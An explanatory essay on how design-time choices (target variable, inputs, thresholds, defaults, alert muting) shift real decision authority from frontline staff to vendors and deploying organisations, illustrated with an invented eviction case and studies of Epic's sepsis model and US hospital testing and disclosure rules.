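# How decision authority moves to the people who design and configure predictive tools

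## Which decisions are made before a case arrives

Predictive tools are computer programs that use records of past cases to estimate how a new case will turn out. Hospitals use them to identify patients who may be getting worse, employers to sort job applications, child welfare agencies to choose which reports to investigate, and landlords and lenders to screen applicants. The tool usually gives each case a numerical score, which may or may not be a probability. Someone then acts on the score or leaves the case alone.

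The vendor builds and supplies the tool. The deploying organisation is the hospital, employer, landlord or agency that uses it on people. Frontline staff, such as nurses, recruiters, caseworkers and property managers, handle individual cases. Design-time decisions are choices people make while building or configuring the tool that settle or narrow later decisions about individuals. Much of what happens to a case depends on these choices, even though frontline staff appear to outsiders to make the decision.

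### Five choices behind a missing phone call

An invented case shows where such choices are made. Ruth is 61 and rents a flat from a housing association. Her city runs a service that helps tenants before they lose their homes. The service has bought a tool that scores every tenant of the participating landlords each Monday, and caseworkers phone those with high scores to offer debt advice. In March Ruth's employer cuts her hours, and she pays her rent late twice. The tool gives her a score of 12%, and nobody phones her. In June her landlord goes to court to evict her.

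No caseworker decided against Ruth. Omar, who covers her district, never saw her name.

The vendor first chose a target variable, the recorded outcome a model learns to predict, which is often a stand-in for what people care about. The city cares about people losing their homes, but courts record eviction filings, so the vendor trained the model to predict a filing within six months. Tenants who move out after a threatening letter, without a court filing, never appear in those records, so they count as good outcomes in the training data.

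The vendor then chose the input data, the records the model uses for each case. It used rent ledgers and earlier court filings because every landlord could supply them. Ruth's ledger looks harmless, with two late payments after nine punctual years. The one fact that would have alarmed Omar, that she had lost hours at work, is in a payroll system the tool can't access.

The head of the city's service set the threshold, the score at which the service starts to treat a case differently. She chose 20% because that produces about as many calls as three caseworkers can make in a week, so Ruth didn't get the call she would have received at 10%.

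The default is what happens to a case if nobody intervenes. In Ruth's city, an unflagged record lapses until the following Monday. The service could instead have configured the tool to send every tenant in arrears an offer of advice unless a caseworker stopped the letter. Putri and Syahrina (2026), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, use a scale by the scholar Boos that classifies systems largely by their default. "Preparing" systems supply information and a person decides. "Suggesting" systems recommend something that a person must approve or override. "Offloading" systems carry out the decision unless a person steps in, and "superseding" systems leave no person in the process. Changing a system from suggesting to offloading may take a single setting, but a person must then act to stop a decision instead of to approve it.

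Somebody also designed what frontline staff see. Omar's screen lists the flagged tenants with a red or amber label. It leaves out the percentage, the tenants just under the cutoff and the age of the data. Omar is free to phone Ruth anyway. That would be an override, a frontline decision that departs from what the tool recommends or triggers. But he would have to think of her unprompted, among several thousand tenants.

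These choices constrain Omar to different degrees. He can ignore an amber label, and he can phone someone the tool passed over if he happens to know about her, but he cannot consult a record that the vendor never connected. Who makes each choice also varies in real deployments. A hospital may set the alert level on a vendor's sepsis model, and an employer may configure the screening rules on a hiring platform.

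### The value judgment inside a threshold

A threshold commits the service to a view about how bad one kind of mistake is compared with another, even though it looks like a technical setting and, in Ruth's city, came from a staffing calculation.

Suppose the score is a calibrated probability, meaning that of every 100 tenants with a score of 12%, about 12 do go on to face an eviction filing. Write p for that probability. Let C_FP be the cost of a needless action (a false positive). Let C_FN be the cost of a missed case (a false negative), counted as the extra harm compared with a case that someone caught. Phoning a tenant has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the call is needless with probability 1 − p. Not phoning has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is worthwhile when the first figure is no larger than the second, which rearranges to:

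p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The formula also works in reverse, so anyone who sets a threshold t acts as if a missed case were (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is 19 at a 5% threshold (0.95/0.05) and 4 at a 20% threshold (0.80/0.20). *Extensions to decision curve analysis* infers a patient's preferences in the same way: a man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below, considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

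The head of Ruth's service never said that an eviction is only four times as bad as an unneeded phone call, and she would probably deny it. She could defend the ratio by arguing that a needless call takes a slot from a tenant who needs one, so it does more harm than wasting half an hour of Omar's time. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about health systems with long waiting lists, where false positives delay treatment for patients who need it. A very low threshold is therefore not necessarily the humane one. But this defence is an argument about how much harm each error does, and nobody in the invented city had to make it.

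Some designers state the ratio openly. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate kidneys from deceased donors, compares keeping a kidney in the ordinary sequence of offers with routing it outside that sequence. The study sets seven ratios in advance, which treat wrongly taking a kidney out of sequence as anywhere from a tenth as bad as the opposite mistake to nine times as bad. By the formula, the probability required to keep a kidney in sequence then ranges from 91% down to 10%, with no change to the prediction. One set of results uses a ratio of one half, which gives a threshold of two thirds.

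Wynants and colleagues call it a myth that a statistician can find the right threshold in the data. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They set the harm of a needless operation at 5, the percentage of such patients who suffer severe complications. They set the harm of a missed cancer at 95 and of a detected one at 15, since some patients do badly even when doctors find the disease early. The benefit of detection is the difference, 80, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

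Lowering the threshold generally raises the tool's sensitivity, which is the share of true cases it flags, and reduces its positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. A vendor who quotes a single sensitivity for a model has therefore already assumed a threshold. The percentages below come from Wynants and colleagues, whose data had a cancer rate of 41%. The last two columns convert them into approximate counts per 1,000 women.

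| Threshold | Miss counts as | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Missed cancers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 16 false alarms | 98% | 64% | 8 | 230 |
| 20% | 4 false alarms | 93% | 76% | 29 | 118 |
| 31% | 2.2 false alarms | 88% | 80% | 49 | 89 |
| 50% | 1 false alarm | 76% | 85% | 98 | 59 |

A statistical search told only to minimise mistakes would pick the 31% threshold, which produces about 138 mistakes per 1,000 women, compared with 238 at the 6% threshold. But by the figures above, those 138 mistakes do more than twice as much harm as the 238, because they include 41 more missed cancers. Counting all mistakes equally is also a judgment about harm, and a strange one for cancer, because it treats a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm.

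The threshold depends partly on facts, such as complication rates and how well the action works. It also depends on a judgment of how bad each harm is, which no measurement supplies. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, take a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes serious side effects in 1% of patients. If the two harms are judged equally bad, the drug is worth giving only above a 10% risk of heart attack. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. By the same reasoning, a city whose phone calls prevent hardly any evictions should set a higher threshold than a city whose calls work.

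Patients and doctors also differ on where the threshold should be. Vickers and colleagues describe a patient with school-age children who wants to find any lethal cancer early, and an older patient whose doctor doubts that early detection would help. A doctor can use a different threshold for each, but a threshold fixed in software applies the same trade-off to both. Wynants and colleagues recommend showing risk as a continuous value when there is time to discuss it, but accept that emergency medicine often needs fixed risk groups tied to fixed actions.

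The vendor's choice of target variable changes what the city's threshold means. *The threshold model revisited* makes a similar point about medicine, where the threshold calculation depends on how one defines the disease. If Ruth's vendor had predicted completed evictions instead of court filings, missed cases would have been worse on average, and a city weighing the harms in the same way would have needed a lower threshold. A city that buys the tool without asking what it predicts cannot work out which ratio it is adopting.

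This arithmetic works only if the score is a probability. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction from a cancer model by ten. This doesn't change the ranking of patients or any measure of accuracy that depends only on ranking, but a man with a 40% risk is now told that his risk is 4%, and he declines the biopsy. Many commercial tools give scores on a scale such as 0 to 100, so the threshold on the settings page doesn't show how misses are weighed against false alarms. If 8 in 100 cases with a score of 60 are true cases, a threshold of 60 implies that a miss is 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If 30 in 100 are, the same threshold implies a ratio of 2.3.

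To find out which ratio applies, the deploying organisation has to test the tool on its own data, which is called local validation. The tests may have to cover more than one threshold setting. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that calibration allows users to move a threshold correctly when costs or the mix of cases change, and that a model can be calibrated at only a single point. If an organisation moves the threshold away from that point, it can no longer tell what trade-off it has chosen.

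### The right to decide and control over the decision

Omar had the right to phone Ruth but almost no chance to use it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, gave economists terms for this gap. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, while real authority is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds the formal right. In one of their examples, a company's shareholders have limited control over the board, while top executives may dominate the board and themselves rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

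In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look identical at first. At least one would be very damaging to the superior, and at least one to the subordinate. Both put effort into learning what the projects are worth. The superior becomes informed with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, and she approves it because it has some expected value for her, while picking blind might leave her with a damaging project. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The subordinate's proposal therefore determines the choice with probability (1 − E)e.

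If a subordinate is informed 80% of the time and his superior is informed half the time, he effectively decides 40% of cases. If she is informed only a tenth of the time, he effectively decides 72%. She keeps the formal right to overrule him in all of them. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates in this way, including a superior with too many matters to oversee and decisions too urgent to investigate. In their account, rubber-stamping is a sensible response to knowing less than the person who makes the proposal.

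The model's agents are people, so applying it to software is an extension. The caseworker takes the superior's place, and the tool and the people who designed it together take the subordinate's. The term (1 − E)e carries over fairly well, because a caseworker with forty flagged files and an afternoon to clear them will approve most of the proposals on the screen. Other parts fit badly. The model's subordinate works harder when the superior interferes less, but a finished tool makes no effort. The model's superior chooses how much to learn, whereas the designer of Omar's screen had partly fixed E for him by leaving out the percentages and the near misses. The model also requires a proposal, and Ruth's case never produced one, so Omar had nothing to approve or refuse.

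*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who can give a decision to a human agent or an AI. The AI's choices match her wishes more closely, but she also needs to keep the human motivated to learn about the options. When she wants the human's effort, she is more likely to leave the decision to the human, to spend less on making the AI reliable, and to adopt an AI that may be biased. The organisation therefore also settles the tool's quality in advance, for reasons that have little to do with the people the tool will score.

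### From the grant officer to the system designer

Authority over Dutch student grants shifted within one office over several decades. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, begin with officials who had great leeway in judging each applicant's talent and need. That leeway was not always benign. Officials gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Bovens and Zouridis call such an office a street-level bureaucracy, following the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who argued that officials who deal directly with citizens in effect make policy.

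The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Automating one step forced it to standardise the steps before it, which left officials less leeway. By the early 1980s the computer generated a proposed decision and the official pressed a button to accept it, though the official was still formally responsible. In 1986 a new law set out the assessment in great detail, and a new agency replaced the grant officers with clerks who typed in students' forms. In this screen-level bureaucracy, a person assessed an application only if the student objected. From about 1996 the clerks' jobs began to disappear as well, as students entered their own data and the system drew on the records of tax offices and municipalities. In the resulting system-level bureaucracy, staff build, maintain and connect the systems, which process routine cases without staff involvement.

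Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion has moved to the designers, who must decide which definitions to use and how to make vague legal terms precise. For example, an administrative court rejected the way the designers of the grant system had translated the rules on travel expenses. A mistaken line of code affects every student to whom it applies, while a grant officer's misreading would have affected only the students on his own list.

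They do not regret the loss of the old office, because officials can no longer look out of the window to see who came by car. They also cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems fully supported them. The same research found most errors where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too much, so they suggest that the screen-level bureaucracy may be the worst of the three arrangements. They limit their claim to large agencies that process thousands of cases under detailed if-then rules, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

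That limit matters for predictive tools. The grant system calculated what a statute entitled a student to, so the court could compare its code with the law, but no statute sets a 20% threshold for phone calls.

Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later revised this account in *Automated Discretion*. System designers now share their discretion with software teams who propose small changes one at a time, and with data analysts who look for patterns of risk. Agencies have also linked their systems into chains. The Dutch tax authority's computers decide about 90% of 11 million annual returns, and other agencies that pay means-tested benefits then use the resulting income figures in their own decisions. Fraud-risk rules written in advance select the returns that reach an official. An official may therefore have full discretion over a case but no say in which cases arrive. In the two systems the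 chapter examines, for child benefit and income tax, even the IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the software.

Formal authority stayed where it was during these changes. Zouridis and colleagues point out that ministers and top managers must still approve each new link or application. How much control that approval gives them depends on how well they understand the proposal. This is Aghion and Tirole's E, the probability that the superior is informed, applied one level higher in the hierarchy.

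Putri and Syahrina reviewed 21 empirical studies from 2020 to 2025 and found that the effect of automation on discretion varied by sector. Discretion fell more in employment services, where decisions were already highly standardised. Police officers kept the most discretion, though that finding comes from a single study.

Staff may also take discretion back. In *Displacement as Regulation* (2017), Raso studied caseworkers in Ontario Works, a Canadian social assistance programme, after it adopted new case management software. The software threatened to turn them into data entry clerks. They became expert at data entry and learned to translate and enter a client's details so that the system produced the decision they thought the client's needs and the law required. Kathy Dobson interviewed caseworkers and welfare recipients for *Living in Algorithmic Governance* (2022), a dissertation on the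 province's software. She found that unofficial ways of getting round the system were still in use, even though it had removed much of the caseworkers' discretion.

Raso's study is good evidence that software does not simply end frontline judgment, and it also counts against the view that designers hold all the real authority. But the caseworkers regained authority through techniques that their colleagues knew about and that managers, auditors and recipients could not see. If a client did badly because her caseworker was less skilled at the keyboard, or less sympathetic, her file would not show it. These techniques also depend on who enters the data. Ontario's caseworkers typed in their clients' details themselves, whereas Dutch child benefit draws largely on data that other agencies have already recorded. Ruth's score came straight from her landlord's ledger, which Omar could not edit and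 had no reason to open.

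## Sepsis alerts: the vendor's model and the hospital's threshold

Sepsis is a reaction to infection so severe that it damages the patient's organs. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so hospitals want a warning before the condition becomes obvious at the bedside. Many rely on the Epic Sepsis Model from Epic Systems, an electronic health record vendor. Epic has 41% of the American inpatient market, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

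Every 15 minutes, the model automatically uses each adult patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, so someone who stays two days receives almost 200 scores. When a score reaches the hospital's threshold, an alert prompts a clinician to consider treatment for sepsis, but nothing appears for lower scores.

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018 and version 2 in 2022. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, according to figures from Epic in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

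### What Epic fixes and what the hospital fixes

Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, tested version 2 before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe how the work was split. Together with the other studies of version 2, their account gives this division:

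| Choice | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Type of model, and the settings that govern its training (hyperparameters) | Epic |
| Inputs the model reads | Epic |
| Target variable | Epic |
| Matching each input to a field in the local record | Hospital |
| Retraining on local patients | Hospital, if it chooses to |
| Threshold | Hospital, with a starting value from Epic |
| Muting of repeat alerts | Hospital |

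Version 2 is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, a large collection of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the earlier ones' errors. Epic started from 900 candidate variables and built the model on 66 features, including age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medication. A hospital can't add something important that it thinks Epic left out.

Some of the hospital's choices look clerical. Mass General Brigham had to match each input to its local equivalent, and it retrained the model on about 250,000 of its own patient visits from early 2023. Its version counts a blank entry for oxygen delivery as room air, so if a nurse forgets to record that a patient is on oxygen, the model treats the patient as breathing without help.

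Epic advises hospitals to disregard first-hour scores for patients who have no blood count yet, because those scores are erratic. If a hospital follows this advice, no alert threshold it chooses will affect these patients during that hour. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition within the first hour and had no blood count, compared with 10% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital can reduce this group by drawing and testing blood faster, but not by changing the software's settings.

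### Version 1 and the argument over its threshold

Version 1 was a penalised logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs, and every customer got the same weights. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, about 7% of which involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, which amounts to about 1,700 missed cases and 6,000 false alerts.

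They also reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold. That threshold would suit a rapid response team, which wants to assess many patients, while attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. Epic added that each health system has to set thresholds for each type of user, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Those 183 are about 7% of the sepsis cases in the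 study.

The reply addresses the false alerts but not the missed cases. Any patient whose score reaches a higher threshold has also reached 6, so raising the threshold could not have caught any of the 67% of sepsis cases that were missed, and would probably have added to them. The reply also doesn't address the AUC, which is the same at every threshold. According to Jercich, 6 was within the range that Epic recommended.

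Two years later Epic made the opposite complaint, that a study had set the threshold several points higher than most of its customers do. The study, reported in August 2023, found that the model missed a higher share of true cases than some older bedside scores and was slower to give warning. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic responded that each organisation chooses its own threshold and that the study's higher setting would make alerts less timely.

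Each reply is correct about what a threshold does, and Epic has good reason to leave the choice to the hospital, because Epic can't know how many nurses are on duty in a given ward or whether a rapid response team exists to answer a large number of alerts. But if every test result applies only to the threshold the testers picked, a hospital needs a test at its own threshold on its own patients, and it has to run that test itself. Without it, the hospital has formal authority over the threshold but lacks the information it needs for real authority in Aghion and Tirole's model.

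The hospital's choice is also limited, because a threshold can only trade missed cases against false alerts. The model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63, so every threshold gave a poor trade-off.

Part of the 2021 dispute concerned the target variable. One of the study's authors said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, based only on billing codes, was imprecise and had little clinical meaning. The inputs were also a problem, because version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Dutta and colleagues cite an evaluation in which version 1's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when evaluators counted only scores from before treatment began. On that evidence, the model's scores partly reflected suspicions the doctors already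 had.

The model did no better in later tests elsewhere. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of version 1, covering 11 sites, and found an AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals, so a hospital could not safely rely even on a neighbour's validation.

### Four health systems, four thresholds

Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site and every threshold when Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. All four had retrained the model on their own patients before switching it on. Version 2 also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers judged its predictions against the moment clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, a test on which version 1 had done badly.

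To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at each site at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last column below is converted from their figures.

| Health system | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | AUC | Positive predictive value | False alerts per 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | about 165 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | about 110 |
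| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | about 60 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | about 40 |

If all four had set the threshold at 25, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, because it needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60%. Emory and MetroHealth would have caught more than 60%, but with more false alerts. Four boards could therefore choose the same threshold and unknowingly adopt different policies.

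Retraining did not make the scores comparable across hospitals. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that is present when patients arrive than sepsis that develops during a stay. At Emory 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, which takes many complex patients. Michigan can do little to change its mix of patients, and at equal sensitivity its staff get about four times as many false alerts per visit as MetroHealth's.

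The figures in the table count each visit once, but staff receive alerts one at a time. Evaluating each score separately, the researchers estimated that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours.

All these accuracy figures may be slightly too high. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. The count therefore omits patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated, much as the records behind Ruth's score omitted tenants who left without a court filing. The alerts were also live, so an alert could lead clinicians to take the culture and give the antibiotics that made it count as correct. However, the researchers note that sepsis rates at the four sites did not change after the switch and that all four had already been using version 1 for alerts.

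### What a threshold of 25 does at Tufts

Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of version 2 of its sepsis model and leaves the final value to each health system. Tufts Medicine, which runs three hospitals in the Boston area, tested that threshold in silent mode, meaning that the model produced scores but clinicians did not see them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 31,951 hospitalisations, including emergency visits, between mid-August and the end of October 2024.

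Of the 31,951 patients, 1,049 (3.3%) had sepsis. At a threshold of 25, the tool detected 650 of these cases and missed 399, a sensitivity of 62%. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it correctly did not flag, was 87.6%, so about 3,830 of the 30,902 patients without sepsis were falsely flagged.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 25 | 650 | about 3,830 | about 4,480 |
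| Score stayed below 25 | 399 | about 27,070 | about 27,470 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

The positive predictive value is 650 out of 4,480, or 14.5%, so there were about six false alerts for every true one. Over the 77 days of the study, the three hospitals together would have flagged about 50 patients a day without sepsis and 8 with it, and missed another 5 with it. A patient with sepsis counted as caught if the score reached 25 at some point in the eight hours before onset. Half of the 650 catches came less than two hours before onset.

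Compared with having no tool, the alerts at this threshold give the hospital in the table 650 early warnings and 3,830 needless ones. Switching them on makes sense only if the hospital believes that missing a case is at least 5.9 times as bad as a false alert (3,830/650). Plenty of clinicians would accept that, since a needless check takes minutes and untreated sepsis kills. But 5.9 is an average over everyone flagged. Patients who only just reach 25 are presumably less likely to have sepsis than those who score 70, so keeping the threshold as low as 25 implies a higher ratio.

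A single threshold also treats age groups very differently:

| Age | Sepsis cases | Caught | Missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 19 | 35 | about 60 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 262 | 183 | about 1,430 |
| Over 69 | 550 | 369 | 181 | about 2,340 |

These counts are calculated from the sensitivity and specificity that Tuttle and colleagues report for each age group. Patients over 69 made up a quarter of the hospitalisations but received about 60% of the false alerts. Among patients under 34, the tool almost never raised a false alarm but missed nearly two thirds of sepsis cases. A hospital that chose a threshold of 25 from the overall results would have accepted these different trade-offs for older and younger patients without discussing them.

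Tufts tested the standard version of the model, without local retraining, and Tuttle and colleagues expect that retraining would improve it. Their result applies to hospitals that install the model as supplied and keep the suggested threshold.

### Muting repeat alerts

The tool produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient whose score hovers around the threshold could set off alerts all day. Many hospitals therefore silence the tool for some hours after an alert. When Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence at their four sites, the number of alerts fell substantially, but the remaining alerts were no more accurate than before. They recommend that hospitals adopt some form of silencing.

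Tuttle and colleagues also examined how muting affects the tool's ability to distinguish patients with sepsis from those without, and their results are less encouraging. They first had to change how they measured accuracy. The usual method takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC at Tufts was 0.86 by that method. But the method relies on knowing when sepsis will start, which no nurse knows, and it ignores any false alerts that a sepsis patient set off earlier in the stay. Short stays also raise the AUC, because patients without sepsis go home after a median of under five hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm.

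For each hour of each stay, the researchers took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUC dropped to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. When they muted the tool for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance.

Their explanation is that patients who will develop sepsis often set off false alerts early in their stay, and the tool then mutes further alerts during the hours when a warning would be useful. Suppose a patient triggers an alert at 9 a.m. A nurse checks him and finds nothing, and the tool mutes his alerts until 5 p.m. His score climbs steeply from noon, and sepsis sets in at 6 p.m. The nurse gets at most one hour's notice, when she might have had six without muting.

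The figure of 0.53 probably makes muting look worse than it is for patients. In this test the silence and the prediction window both last eight hours, so the silence after an alert that comes too early to count as correct always ends before the sepsis begins. Muting then delays the next warning but does not remove it. The AUC also doesn't measure whether the first alert led someone to watch the patient more closely. Still, a hospital that turns on muting to spare its nurses is deciding in advance that when a nurse dismisses an alert in the morning, there will usually not be another until the evening, even though the nurse judged only the patient's condition at that moment.

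### Three definitions of sepsis at one hospital system

Mass General Brigham also ran the model silently, on 198,494 visits in 2024. Dutta and colleagues then compared its scores with three definitions of sepsis that a computer can apply to hospital records. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, which combines suspected infection with organ dysfunction, and Epic trained version 2 on it. The federal government grades hospitals on SEP-1, which combines older criteria for inflammation with organ dysfunction. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tracks sepsis across the country with the Adult Sepsis Event, which relies on evidence of sustained antibiotic treatment.

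| Definition | Sepsis cases | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The last column uses thresholds chosen to balance sensitivity against specificity. The patients and their scores are the same in every row, and only the definition of sepsis changes. The model's AUC is highest under SEP-1, but the share of alerts that are correct is highest under Sepsis-3. A quality manager whose hospital reports SEP-1 results to the government would find that about 93% of these alerts were false, while a researcher using Sepsis-3 would find that 89% were.

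Even at this one site, the balanced threshold varied with the group of patients. For all patients under Sepsis-3, it was 9, which caught 82% of cases and flagged 21% of all visits, or about 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals. For patients admitted to a ward from the emergency department, it was 18, which caught 69% of their sepsis cases and flagged 36% of the group.

A threshold that balances sensitivity and specificity implies a ratio between the harm of a missed case and the harm of a false alert, as Ruth's 20% did. A common way to balance them is to maximise their sum. This treats missing 1% of the sepsis cases as being as bad as falsely alerting on 1% of the patients without sepsis, so the ratio depends entirely on how common sepsis is in the group. When 2.9% of patients have sepsis, there are 33 patients without it for each one with it, so a missed case counts as much as 33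 false alerts. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, 10% had sepsis, so a missed case counts as much as 9 false alerts.

Dutta and colleagues are cautious about the tool overall. They found it worth using only at low threshold probabilities, which suit hospitals that consider a false alert a very small harm. Even at the highest scores, fewer than half of the flagged patients had sepsis. They know of only one study that linked the model to better outcomes. It compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced alerts, and they consider it open to serious bias. Accuracy doesn't show whether an alert changes care, and research on a related deterioration alert provides better evidence on that question.

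### How many hospitals test their tools

All of these studies come from large health systems with research staff. National figures come from the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. Healthcare Dive, citing an analysis of the survey in *Health Affairs*, reported that 61% of hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

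Newer figures are higher. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, or ONC, is the federal agency that certifies health record software, and it has published results from the 2024 survey for hospitals that use predictive AI:

| Tested locally for | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least some models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
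| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |

The older 61% and 44% are close to ONC's 2023 figures for "all or most models", so they should be compared with 71% and 57%, not with the 82% and 74% that ONC reports first. By that measure, local testing became noticeably more common in a year, though more than four in ten of these hospitals still had not tested most of their models for bias.

The survey probably overstates how much hospitals know about their thresholds. Only about half of hospitals responded, and their answers were self-reported. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the survey asked what proportion of a hospital's tools had been evaluated on local data. A hospital that calculated one AUC can give the same answer as one that compared missed cases and false alerts at ten thresholds. At Tufts, the choice of method alone changed the AUC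 from 0.86 to 0.62. Another 15% of hospitals said they did not know whether anyone had checked their models for accuracy.

Hospitals that used their record vendor's predictive tools reported local testing less often than those that built their own, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Richer hospitals and members of larger systems tested more. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 74% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2025 had models from their record vendor.

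Responsibility within a hospital tends to be shared. In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals told ONC that more than one body was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. The most common was a dedicated committee (66%), followed by department leaders (60%). Having several evaluators may help catch more errors, but it may also leave a ward nurse unsure whom to ask why the threshold is 25.

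### The federal disclosure rule and its repeal

Since the start of 2025, a federal rule has required vendors to give hospitals some of the information they need for these choices. The rule, which ONC finalised in December 2023, applies to vendors that supply predictive tools as part of certified health record software. Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare programmes, so large vendors effectively need it.

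According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the rule requires vendors to make 31 "source attributes" available to users of each tool and to carry out risk management for the tools. The attributes include who built and funded the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, the data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the vendor will maintain it. People in the industry call these disclosures "model cards".

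ONC proposed abolishing the model card requirement in December 2025, as part of a wider rule called HTI-5. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the agency's reasons were that nobody had shown the cards to be clinically useful and that the White House wanted less regulation of AI. ONC issued the final rule on 26 October 2026. It removed 14 of the 60 certification criteria, rather than the 34 originally proposed, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The final rule kept the repeal of the model cards, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

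As of early December 2026, the disclosure requirement remains in force for a few more weeks. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule, takes effect on 27 December, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, except for a few amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027.

ONC's argument about usefulness is somewhat persuasive for sepsis. Only local data, not a model card, could have shown Tufts that a threshold of 25 would miss 399 patients, or shown Michigan that it needed 14 where Emory needed 37. The requirement will also have lasted about two years, which is little time to show a benefit to patients.

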